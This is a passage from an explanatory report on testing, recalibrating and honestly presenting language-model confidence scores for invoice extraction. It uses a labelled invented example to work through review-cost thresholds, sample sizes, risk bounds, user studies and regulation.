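| High | 800 | 720 | 80 | 90% | ±2 points |
| Medium | 150 | 105 | 45 | 70% | ±7 points |
| Low | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | ±14 points |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 85% | ±2 points |

Accuracy rises with the rating, so the ratings contain some information. But 80 of the 150 errors have the highest rating, and a clerk who checks only the "medium" and "low" totals will miss them.

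To compute the AUROC, the team pairs each of the 850 correct totals with each of the 150 wrong ones, which makes 127,500 pairs. The correct total has the higher rating in 720 × 70 + 105 × 25 = 53,025 of them. The two ratings are the same in another 62,950, and each tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{53{,}025 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 62{,}950}{127{,}500} \approx 0.66$$

This is slightly below the values of about 0.7 that researchers measured for stated confidence on real invoices. Nearly half of the pairs are ties, mostly because both totals are rated "high".

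Counting errors this way is also a good check on published claims. Kumar reports that accuracy is 73.3% for all fields and 99.1% for those that remain after the lowest-scored 20% are sent to review. These figures can't describe the same set of fields. If 26.7 of every 100 fields are wrong, reviewing 20 removes at most 20 errors and leaves at least 6.7 among the 80 accepted fields, so their accuracy can't be higher than 91.6%.

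### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that checking a total costs $2, that the clerk always finds the error if there is one, and that an error nobody catches costs the firm $50. If an answer has a probability *q* of being wrong, a review costs *c* and a missed error costs *L*, then accepting the answer costs *qL* on average and reviewing it costs *c*. Accepting is cheaper when:

$$qL < c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{c}{L}$$

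If a review costs $2 and a missed error costs $50, the firm should accept an answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 4%. The "high" totals are wrong 10% of the time, so the firm should review them all. If a missed error costs $10 instead, the limit rises to 20%, and the firm should accept the "high" totals and review the rest.

The table gives the cost of each policy for the 1,000 invoices.

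| Policy | Missed error costs $50 | Missed error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $7,500 | $1,500 |
| Review "low" only | $6,350 | $1,350 |
| Review "medium" and "low" | $4,400 | $1,200 |
| Review everything | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Compared with reviewing everything, accepting the "high" totals costs the firm an extra $2,400 in one column and saves it $800 in the other, even though the ratings and their AUROC are the same in both. Accepting them saves money only if a missed error costs less than $20. A supplier therefore can't recommend a threshold without knowing what an error costs the client. A threshold that suits document tagging, like the one Box suggests, may be far too loose for payments.

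The rule relies on two assumptions that *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) states openly for its own method: the probabilities are calibrated, and reviewers make no mistakes. The framework leaves imperfect reviewers to future work, but the change is simple. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors, reviewing costs *c* + *mqL*, and the firm should accept the answer when:

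$$q < \frac{c}{(1-m)L}$$

If a clerk misses one error in five, the limit rises from 4% to 5%. Lonkar's rule for sending cases to review also includes the errors that remain after review. Reviewers can also change correct values by mistake, which Lonkar recommends counting separately.

Many firms can't review everything. If the clerks have time for only 200 of the 1,000 totals and a missed error costs $50, checking a random 200 would find about 30 errors and bring the total cost to $6,400. Checking the "medium" and "low" totals instead would bring it to $4,400, so using the ratings saves $2,000. The ratings still aren't good enough to justify skipping a review that the firm has time to do.

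When review time is short, the size of the possible loss matters too. A total with a 10% chance of a $500 error has an expected loss of $50, ten times that of a total with a 50% chance of a $10 error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, the cost of review and whether a reviewer can fix it. The evidence for ranking by all four factors is modest. In the paper's benchmark, when reviewers could check 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone exposed users to nearly as few wrong answers as the full ranking did.

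When the cost of an error is hard to state, as with a wrong answer about a patient's medicine, the user can choose an acceptable error rate instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes this approach and gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver. The choice still implies a price for errors. If a review costs $2, reviewing any individual answer with more than a 1% chance of being wrong means treating a missed error as worth $200.

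### How many labelled cases are enough

The 90% accuracy of the "high" totals is an estimate from a sample of 800. Its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 800), or about 1.1 points, and the 95% margin is about ±2 points, so the true error rate is probably between 8% and 12%. That range is too high for a limit of 4% and low enough for a limit of 20%. If a missed error cost $18, the limit would be 11.1%, which falls inside the range, so we couldn't tell from this sample whether to accept the "high" totals.

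A sample without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate were 4%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.96ⁿ. To support a rate below 4% with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

$$0.96^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 74$$

A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the limit, which gives 75. Lower limits require many more cases.

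| Cost of a missed error, with a $2 review | Error rate must be below | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 14 |
| $50 | 4% | 74 |
| $100 | 2% | 149 |
| $200 | 1% | 299 |

If one error turns up, the firm needs 117 labelled cases instead of 74 to support the 4% limit. The firm should decide in advance how many cases to label, because labelling until the result looks good makes it more likely to conclude wrongly that the limit is met.

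A score can fail the test even if its true error rate is well below the limit. With 300 cases, a team can find at most six errors and still support the claim that the true rate is below 4%. If the true rate is 2%, the team will find more than six errors about 39% of the time. A larger sample reduces this risk.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces a raw score with an accuracy measured on checked examples. The simplest version, histogram binning, uses the average accuracy at each score level, so "high" might become 90%, "medium" 70% and "low" 50%. It works well when a score has few levels and each level has plenty of examples. With 100 levels and 1,000 examples, many averages would depend on a handful of cases.

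Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, so it needs fewer examples:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

If the team codes "low", "medium" and "high" as *s* = 0, 1 and 2, the best fit to the invented data has *a* ≈ 1.17 and *b* ≈ −0.18. The curve predicts accuracies of 46%, 73% and 90%, which differ slightly from the measured ones because a curve with only two parameters can't match all three exactly.

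Isotonic regression finds the probabilities closest to the outcomes without assuming a particular curve. It requires that a higher score never get a lower probability. In the example it gives 90%, 70% and 50%, since accuracy already rises with the rating. If 40 of the 50 "low" totals had been right, "low" would have had 80% accuracy against 70% for "medium". Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and give both a probability of 72.5% (145 right out of 200). With a finely graded score and few examples, it can fit chance variation in the sample.

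*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) lists all three among the traditional methods and notes that they don't require extra runs of the language model. The team should measure the result on examples it didn't use for the fit, because group averages always have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on the fitting data when each rating is its own group.

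Recalibrating the scores may not take many labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples from a new source of data restored most of the calibration, reportedly because a model's ranking of its answers carries over to new data better than its confidence levels do. Kumar suggests that about 165 examples are enough for a score that combines several signals. Samples of these sizes can help correct large calibration errors, but at 90% accuracy, an estimate from 50 examples has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is too wide to show that an error rate is below 4%.

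None of these methods can separate answers that share a rating. In the example, all 800 totals rated "high" get about 90%, including the 80 wrong ones. Recalibrating by group averages leaves the AUROC at 0.66, and the new percentages have a Brier score of 0.116, not much better than the 0.128 from giving every total 85%.

The firm needs another signal to separate the "high" totals. Suppose it checks whether net and tax add up to the total. Of the "high" totals, 500 pass, and 10 of those are wrong. The other 300 fail or can't be checked, and 70 of those are wrong. The error rate among those that pass is 2%, below the 4% limit, so the firm can accept them and review the other 500 of its 1,000 totals. Missed errors still cost $50 each, or $500 in all, and the reviews cost $1,000. The total cost is $1,500, compared with $2,000 for reviewing everything.

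### Bounding the error rate among accepted answers

Selective prediction means accepting an answer only if its score reaches a threshold. A firm may want assurance that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen level, and several methods choose the threshold to put a statistical bound on that error rate. Some of these are conformal methods. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains how their guarantees differ. Conformal prediction usually produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, while conformal risk control limits the average of a loss. Neither automatically limits the error rate among accepted answers, which is the rate the firm with the invoices wants to control.

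*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a procedure for setting the threshold. For each candidate threshold, the software counts the labelled answers whose scores reach it and the errors among them. It then calculates an upper bound, the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with those counts. The software starts with the strictest threshold and moves to looser ones, stopping as soon as the bound exceeds the error limit.

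In the invented example, the procedure starts with the "high" totals, which are 80 errors in 800. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the error rate is about 12%. If the limit is 4%, the procedure stops there and the firm accepts nothing. If the limit is 20%, "high" passes. Adding "medium" brings the total to 125 errors in 950 and the bound to about 15%. Adding "low" raises the bound to about 17%, which is still under the limit, so the firm may accept everything.

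That last result contradicts the cost rule, by which the firm should review "medium" and "low" when a missed error costs $10. The procedure limits the average error rate of all accepted answers, so the many correct "high" totals can offset high error rates in a few groups. Accepting everything keeps the average below 20% but costs $1,500, while reviewing the lower two groups costs $1,200. A firm that knows its costs should apply the cost rule to each group and use the upper bound to check whether it has enough evidence.

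The bound makes a practical difference. Jung and colleagues had language models choose the better of two summaries and wanted at least 90% agreement with people. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 labelled cases for setting the threshold. With GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled cases also met it on new cases in only 47.5% of the splits. A threshold that only just passes on one sample will often fail on the next. A sequence of models with tested thresholds met the target in 90.8% of the splits and still covered 55.7% of the cases, compared with 57.7% for the untested threshold.

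Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier method uses the same kind of bound but searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Each threshold tested is another chance for one to pass by luck, so they divide the permitted risk of failure among them. With 1,000 labelled cases, the method tests ten thresholds, each with a tenth of the permitted risk.

A published guarantee can also be wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an existing method, LEC, exceeds its own error limit. LEC searches all thresholds and takes the loosest one that passes. The measured error rate can fall as well as rise as the threshold loosens, so a lucky run of correct answers can make a bad threshold pass. The paper's fix starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and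 searches only a short distance beyond it. When that starting point is close to the error limit, the method can loosen the threshold only slightly and sometimes accepts nothing.

Their guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration samples and future cases, so a firm with one sample and one threshold could be unlucky and exceed the limit. Jung and colleagues' guarantee applies to the particular threshold the firm has chosen, with an agreed chance that it fails. A buyer who reads "error below 5%, guaranteed" should ask which kind of guarantee it is.

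All of these guarantees require labelled cases that resemble future ones. Usually the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that the labelled and future cases could be shuffled together without changing their statistical pattern. Some methods make the stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one unchanging source. The labels must also be correct. The guarantees hold even with a bad score, but a bad score leaves few answers to accept.

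Jin and colleagues tested confidence scores on invoices and order forms. With a limit of 10% errors, the firm could accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields using the models' stated confidence or sampling agreement, but 49% to 72% using a combined score. The combined score had an AUROC above 0.9. Its inputs included image quality, the value's position on the page, arithmetic checks, agreement with a second model, and stated confidence, which ranked in the middle by importance. Many payment processes would need an error limit well below 10%, which would reduce the share of fields accepted.

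### What changes after launch

#### A new model version

A new model version can change the ratings without changing the answers much, which is why Microsoft tells customers to recalibrate when they switch models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested this on models that score other models' answers. With a fixed acceptance threshold, the old and new versions' scores led to the same decision on 87.9% of answers. After recalibration with isotonic regression on half of a set of 48 fixed answers, agreement on the other half rose to 90.9%. The set was small, and recalibration reduced agreement in about one in nine random splits.

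Some of the difference between versions can be ordinary variation between runs. In the paper, a Qwen model scored the same answers twice with the same version, and the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7, compared with 0.61 between versions. A team should run the old version twice before it attributes every changed rating to an update.

#### New document types

Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the guide to its older form-reading software, says that a field with a score of 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. It also warns that accuracy figures can be unreliable for documents that differ from the training examples, so the firm would need to test whether that rate holds for the documents it receives now.

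#### Reworded instructions

Xia and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They reworded only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and kept the question the same. Depending on the question set, between 12% and 36% of the reworded prompts led to a different answer.

When the answer stayed the same, the stated confidence usually did too. Its standard deviation across the reworded prompts averaged about 1.4 percentage points. When the researchers instead reworded the request for the rating, partly by changing the scale, the average standard deviation was about 8.7 points. A supplier who edits the confidence question therefore needs to repeat the test, even if the extraction prompt is the same.

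Some individual cases are more extreme than the averages. One Mistral model named titanium for all ten versions of an instruction, but stated 100% confidence for five of them and 0% for the other five.

The ratings also barely changed when the meaning of the answer changed. On the paper's measure of this sensitivity, which runs from 0 to 1, stated confidence averaged about 0.06, compared with 0.23 for P(True). A rating that stays the same after a change of wording is therefore weak evidence that the answer is still right, because the model may have given a different total and still rated its confidence "high".

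An ordinary test may not detect this. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same confidence, set by the question's difficulty. This score ignored the answers and still had an AUROC of 0.83. To check for the problem, a team can reword the extraction instruction for a sample of labelled invoices and see whether the rating falls when the new wording turns a correct total into a wrong one. The experiments used questions that models answer from memory, so wording may matter less when the answer is printed on the page.

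#### Small groups in a good average

Suppose 40 of the 800 "high" totals in the invented example come from handwritten invoices, and 20 of those are wrong. The other 760 contain 60 errors, or about 8%. The overall error rate for "high" is still 10%, which is acceptable if a missed error costs $10, but reviewing the 40 handwritten totals would cost $80 and prevent $200 in errors.

Calibration error can vary widely between tasks. *Can AI Grade Its Own Work?* (de Oliveira, Hwang and Nanavati, 2025), a blog post by the healthcare data company IQVIA, reports that the calibration error of GPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.50 across five medical text tasks. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a newer model's average wouldn't show the variation between tasks either.

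Multicalibration, as Yang and colleagues describe it, calibrates a score within many groups at once. A firm can also calculate a separate error bound for each group. Both methods need enough labels in every group. To support an error rate below 4% for handwritten invoices alone, a firm needs 74 error-free handwritten cases, however many printed ones it has checked. Until it has them, it can send all handwritten invoices to review.

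### What to log and when to test again

Lonkar lists what a firm should store for each extracted value: the document and page, the exact text, the converted value, its place on the page, the model version, the confidence and the result of any checks. If the model returned no confidence, the firm should mark it as missing rather than entering 0 or 1. To repeat the test later, the firm also needs the prompt version, the threshold used and the decision to accept or review the value. For each review, it should store what the clerk changed, when and why, and any later correction.

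Reviewers' records aren't enough to measure the error rate of accepted answers. If clerks see only "medium" and "low" totals, the firm learns nothing new about the "high" ones, where most of the errors were, so it also has to send clerks a random sample of accepted totals.

In the invented example, the firm could check 100 accepted "high" totals each month for $200. At the original error rate of 10%, it would find 16 or more errors in only about 4% of months. If the rate doubled to 20%, it would find that many in about 87% of months. Sixteen or more errors would be a sensible signal to stop accepting "high" totals automatically and repeat the full test. A firm with a 1% limit would need a much larger monthly sample.

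The firm can monitor the share of outputs at each rating without labelling new invoices. If "high" suddenly rises from 80% to 97% of invoice totals, or every score becomes 1.0, something has changed and the firm can investigate. A stable share doesn't prove that accuracy is stable, because a model can make more mistakes while writing "high" as often as before.

The firm should repeat the test before it switches to a new model version, changes the extraction or confidence prompt, replaces the text-recognition software or accepts a new type of document. It can run the new setup on the stored invoices and compare the results with the known correct totals. It should also add recent invoices and keep some that nobody has used to adjust the prompt, since repeated tuning on the same examples eventually gives results that don't hold for new ones. If only the costs change, the firm just needs to redo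 the calculation with the existing table. For example, if the cost of a missed error rises from $10 to $50, the firm has to stop accepting the "high" totals that same day.

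## Showing the score to users and describing it to clients

The firm in the invented example now knows that totals rated "high" are wrong 10% of the time. The clerk sees only the word "high", so what the clerk does next depends on how they interpret it.

### What readers can tell from the wording

Many chatbots show no score, so users judge an answer by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

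The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on exam questions and GPT-4o on trivia questions. All three models are now old. They measured each model's confidence from token probabilities, using the probability of the chosen letter for exam questions and P(True) for trivia. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

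| Model and questions | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of this may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, probably less than most people expect of a chatbot.

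In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations saying that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in three lengths. The researchers rotated these versions across the questions, so the stated certainty did not depend on whether the answer was right. The 179 readers still gave clearly higher estimates when the explanation expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

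Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates whose wording happened to match the model's token probabilities, such as "not sure" with a low probability. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. Wording can therefore convey useful information about uncertainty if software chooses it based on a signal such as token probabilities, although the experiment didn't test such a system.

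The people who saw exam questions also had to answer them. When the wording matched the model's confidence, their estimates were better but their answers were no more accurate. Across these experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the correct one. The clerk can usually find the correct total on the invoice.

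### When the displayed score is too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how miscalibrated confidence percentages affect people's decisions. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI system's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its average stated confidence differed between groups.

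| Average confidence shown | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from first to final choice | People who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | No mismatch |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

When the scores were overconfident by ten percentage points, these people lost about 40% of the benefit of the advice. They relied on wrong suggestions more often (41% against 28% on the paper's measure). Underconfidence was about as harmful, because people rejected good suggestions. Chatbots' stated confidence is often off by far more than ten points, though the harm may not grow in proportion.

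Warning users that the scores are inaccurate may not improve their decisions. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the scores were too high or too low, gave feedback after every practice task and summarised the system's performance. About three quarters now recognised the problem, and they relied less on wrong suggestions from the overconfident system. But they also trusted its predictions less overall and rejected more of the right ones, so their final results didn't significantly improve.

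People can learn to correct a biased score if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI system was right. They saw only the system's confidence and learned the outcome after each judgment.

| Displayed confidence | Judgements correct, first 10 trials | Judgements correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
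| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher meant less accurate | 42% | 69% |

They describe the learning with a formula in which *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that a person reads into it:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the system and *w* is how strongly the person responds to changes in the score. After each outcome, both shift a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. At a displayed 50%, the last term is zero, so only *b* matters. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so people went from interpreting a displayed 50% as about 65% to interpreting it as about 13%.

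This result is close to a best case. The scores in the experiment separated right from wrong almost perfectly. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply an AUROC of about 0.998, whereas stated confidence on invoices reaches about 0.7. Every group saw a score that carried some information, yet 44% of the people with the reversed score still failed to learn the pattern. The clerk also gets much poorer feedback than the participants did, especially on totals marked "high" that nobody reviews.

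### Trust is a poor measure of success

A vendor's report that users trust a product more when it shows a score doesn't establish that they make better decisions. In the first city-photo experiment, participants in all three groups reported about the same level of trust, even though the well-calibrated score led to clearly better results.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split using predictions from an ordinary classifier. In one experiment, 150 people in five groups each saw 20 rain forecasts, said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. Calibration lowered the forecasts' expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008, but it didn't noticeably change reported trust or, by itself, make people follow the forecasts more closely.

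For 20 rounds, one of the five groups saw forecasts followed by outcomes that the researchers had picked at random, which made the forecasts worthless. Nizri and colleagues report no apparent difference in how much people said they trusted any of the methods, including this one. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

The forecasts that people followed most closely were ones that Nizri and colleagues had deliberately distorted. Prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks, holds that people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were:

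$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ at 0.71, the value the researchers used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. Their software raises high probabilities before showing them so that the felt probability is closer to the real one. This may be a reasonable way to design a warning, but people can follow a forecast closely and still decide badly. Also, a supplier who prints "90%" beside values that are right 80% of the time has made a false statement about them.

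*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary chatbot product. The researchers gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw the model's own rating of the entire answer, from 0% to 100%, drawn as a red bar. The researchers didn't select answers with good ratings, so people saw the kind of rating such a model normally gives.

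The rating made people less confident in their own answers, but it didn't make them agree with the model more often. Separate ratings for each step of the argument led people to search the web and open links less often, and shading words by token probability led them to agree with the model more. None of these displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were too hard for people without medical training.

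A high score can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was correct made less difference (5.8 against 5.7). Explanations can have the same effect without a score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding them to an AI system's answers raised people's confidence but left their accuracy at about 49%.

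A supplier that wants to know whether displaying the score helps should compare the decisions users make with and without it. It could show the score to half of the clerks for a month, hide it from the other half, and count the wrong totals each group lets through.

### What people think the number means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels and percentages like those in many products. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during their interview. One person took "very confident" to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need for a further check.

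The interviewees didn't much mind low confidence in a right answer, but they considered high confidence in a wrong one a serious failure. Eight people are too few to show how common each view is. In an experiment the researchers also ran with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels slightly affected first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Users of a product often don't learn that until they have acted on the answer.

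### How two professions define their words

US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had to express uncertainty in words long before chatbots did, and both publish definitions of the terms they use.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, ties each likelihood term to a probability range. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. The directive uses "confidence" separately, to describe how well the sources and reasoning support the judgement, so an analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. It tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

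The IPCC makes a similar distinction with different numbers. Its "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and its "very likely" at least 90%. It rates confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence.

"Likely" has a different range in each profession, but a reader can look up both. No such table exists for a chatbot's "medium", and a supplier can't simply write one for the hedging words a model chooses. Liu and Cohan found that the meanings of these words shift between tasks and also differ little from one another. Within a typical set of questions, the consistency behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's different phrases varied by only about 8% of its average.

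For the invented invoices, a usable "medium" would need a definition like this one.

| What the supplier has to fix | "Medium" for invoice totals |
|---|---|
| The claim | The total matches the amount payable on the original invoice |
| The likelihood | About 70% of these totals are right |
| The evidence | 150 labelled totals from live invoices, with a margin of 7 points |
| The scope | This model version, prompt and mix of documents |
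| The action | A clerk checks the total |

The evidence row shows what intelligence analysts mean by "confidence". Suppose the supplier also labels ten handwritten invoices rated "medium" and finds seven right. The measured share is again 70%, but the margin of error is now nearly 30 points. The supplier can't convey both the share and its margin of error with one word on a screen.

The percentage should appear next to a phrase like "very confident". Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people differed widely over what that phrase means, and defining it in a manual won't help a clerk who doesn't read the manual.

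### When a score is a claim about accuracy

Some suppliers define their scores as frequencies. In its transparency note for Content Understanding, Microsoft says that a word it expects to extract correctly 82% of the time gets a confidence value of 0.82. It also says that a large language model assigns the scores to fields. Microsoft gives no measured error rates in the note. It tells customers to run a pilot and gives an example in which they might then accept values scored 0.80 or more without review. If the definition held exactly, one in five values scored 0.80 would be wrong, so a firm that used this threshold for payments could lose a lot of money.

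Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where applicable, help the organisation using the system to interpret its output.

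Neither article mentions confidence scores. If a high-risk system displays one, its supplier would still be wise to explain it, since the score is part of the output the customer has to interpret. Software that only reads supplier invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

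The general US ban on deceptive business practices applies to accuracy claims of any kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's April 2025 complaint, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado had promoted the tool for many kinds of writing, but the model behind it was built for academic text.

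The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. It concerns an advertised accuracy rate and sets no rule for the score on an individual answer. But a supplier who prints "98%" on every invoice is making a similar claim. It would need evidence from the documents its customers process, because the gap between clean PDFs and poor scans is much like the gap between academic text and other text.

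### The client who wants the score anyway

The clients in the forum anecdote heard that the scores wouldn't reflect certainty and asked for them anyway. That warning may have been too strong, because stated confidence usually carries some information and apparently nobody had tested these scores. It would have been more accurate to call them untested than meaningless, but the supplier still has to decide whether to deliver them.

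The argument for delivering the score is that the client is a business that knows what it is buying. It may need a value in a required field so that an old system accepts the record. If nobody acts on the value, it does no harm, and a client who is refused might just go to a competitor that gives no warning. The client may also learn something later by comparing the scores with corrected invoices.

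The condition that nobody acts on the value is the weak point, because people find it hard to ignore a claim of certainty. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers responded to "I am sure" although it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Those readers hadn't received a warning, but people in Li and colleagues' second experiment had, and their results didn't improve. No experiment described here tested a score that people knew to be worthless, so a blunt warning might work better than these results suggest, though only on people who see it.

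The main argument against delivering the score is that the people who use it may not have seen the warning about it. The person who accepts the warning is often a manager or a buyer. A year later, a new clerk sees a green label and a developer sees a field called "confidence", and neither has read the emails that contained the warning. The developer may reasonably write a rule that accepts every total marked "high".

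Such a rule can be expensive. Suppose the model marks 800 of 1,000 totals "high" at random and 150 of the 1,000 are wrong. About 120 errors then go through unreviewed. At the earlier costs of $50 for a missed error and $2 for a review, the firm loses $6,000 on those errors and pays $400 to review the other 200 totals. That comes to $6,400, compared with $2,000 for reviewing everything.

A supplier that names a field "confidence" can foresee that customers will write rules to accept high values and check low ones, because that is what such fields are for. A defender of the client could still argue that any field can be misused and that a supplier isn't responsible for every rule its customers write. That argument is fair for a field with a neutral name but less convincing for this one.

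The supplier can answer most of this objection by attaching the warning to the value. It can name the field "untested_self_rating", return a word instead of a percentage, leave out the colours and keep the field out of the menu customers use to build approval rules. A client who only needs to fill a required field can enter "not tested". If the old system accepts only a number between 0 and 1, any value will look like a measurement, so the supplier should insist that the client disable any rule that uses it.

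With these safeguards, delivering the rating is defensible unless the supplier knows that the client will use it to approve payments, or will show it to patients or other members of the public who have no way to test it. In those cases, a disclosure to the client doesn't protect the people harmed by the errors.

The client's wish is also a good opportunity to offer a test. Checking 300 totals at $2 each costs $600, far less than the $4,400 the bad rule wastes on 1,000 invoices.

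### Two statements a supplier can use

The description should accompany whatever the supplier delivers, both on the screen and in the developer documentation. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends against presenting a model's high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless it has been validated for the specific task and setting. The first statement is for a rating that has not been validated in this way.

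> The language model gave this **untested self-rating** when we asked it to judge its own answer. We have not compared these ratings with correct answers on your documents, so we do not know how often an answer rated "high" is wrong. The rating does not mean that anyone has checked the answer, and it is not a suitable basis for approving answers automatically.

The second is for a tested score and uses the results from the invented invoices, with an invented date.

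> In September 2026, we tested the confidence ratings for invoice totals on 1,000 randomly chosen invoices from your live traffic. Of the totals rated "high", 80 of 800 were wrong (10%), compared with 45 of 150 rated "medium" (30%) and 25 of 50 rated "low" (50%). More than half of all errors had a "high" rating. These figures apply only to the model version, prompt and mix of documents tested. We will repeat the test before we change the model or the prompt.

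The second statement gives error rates because a client can see how many errors to plan for more directly from "10% wrong" than from "90% accurate". It also includes where most of the errors are, which a client couldn't tell from the three percentages alone.
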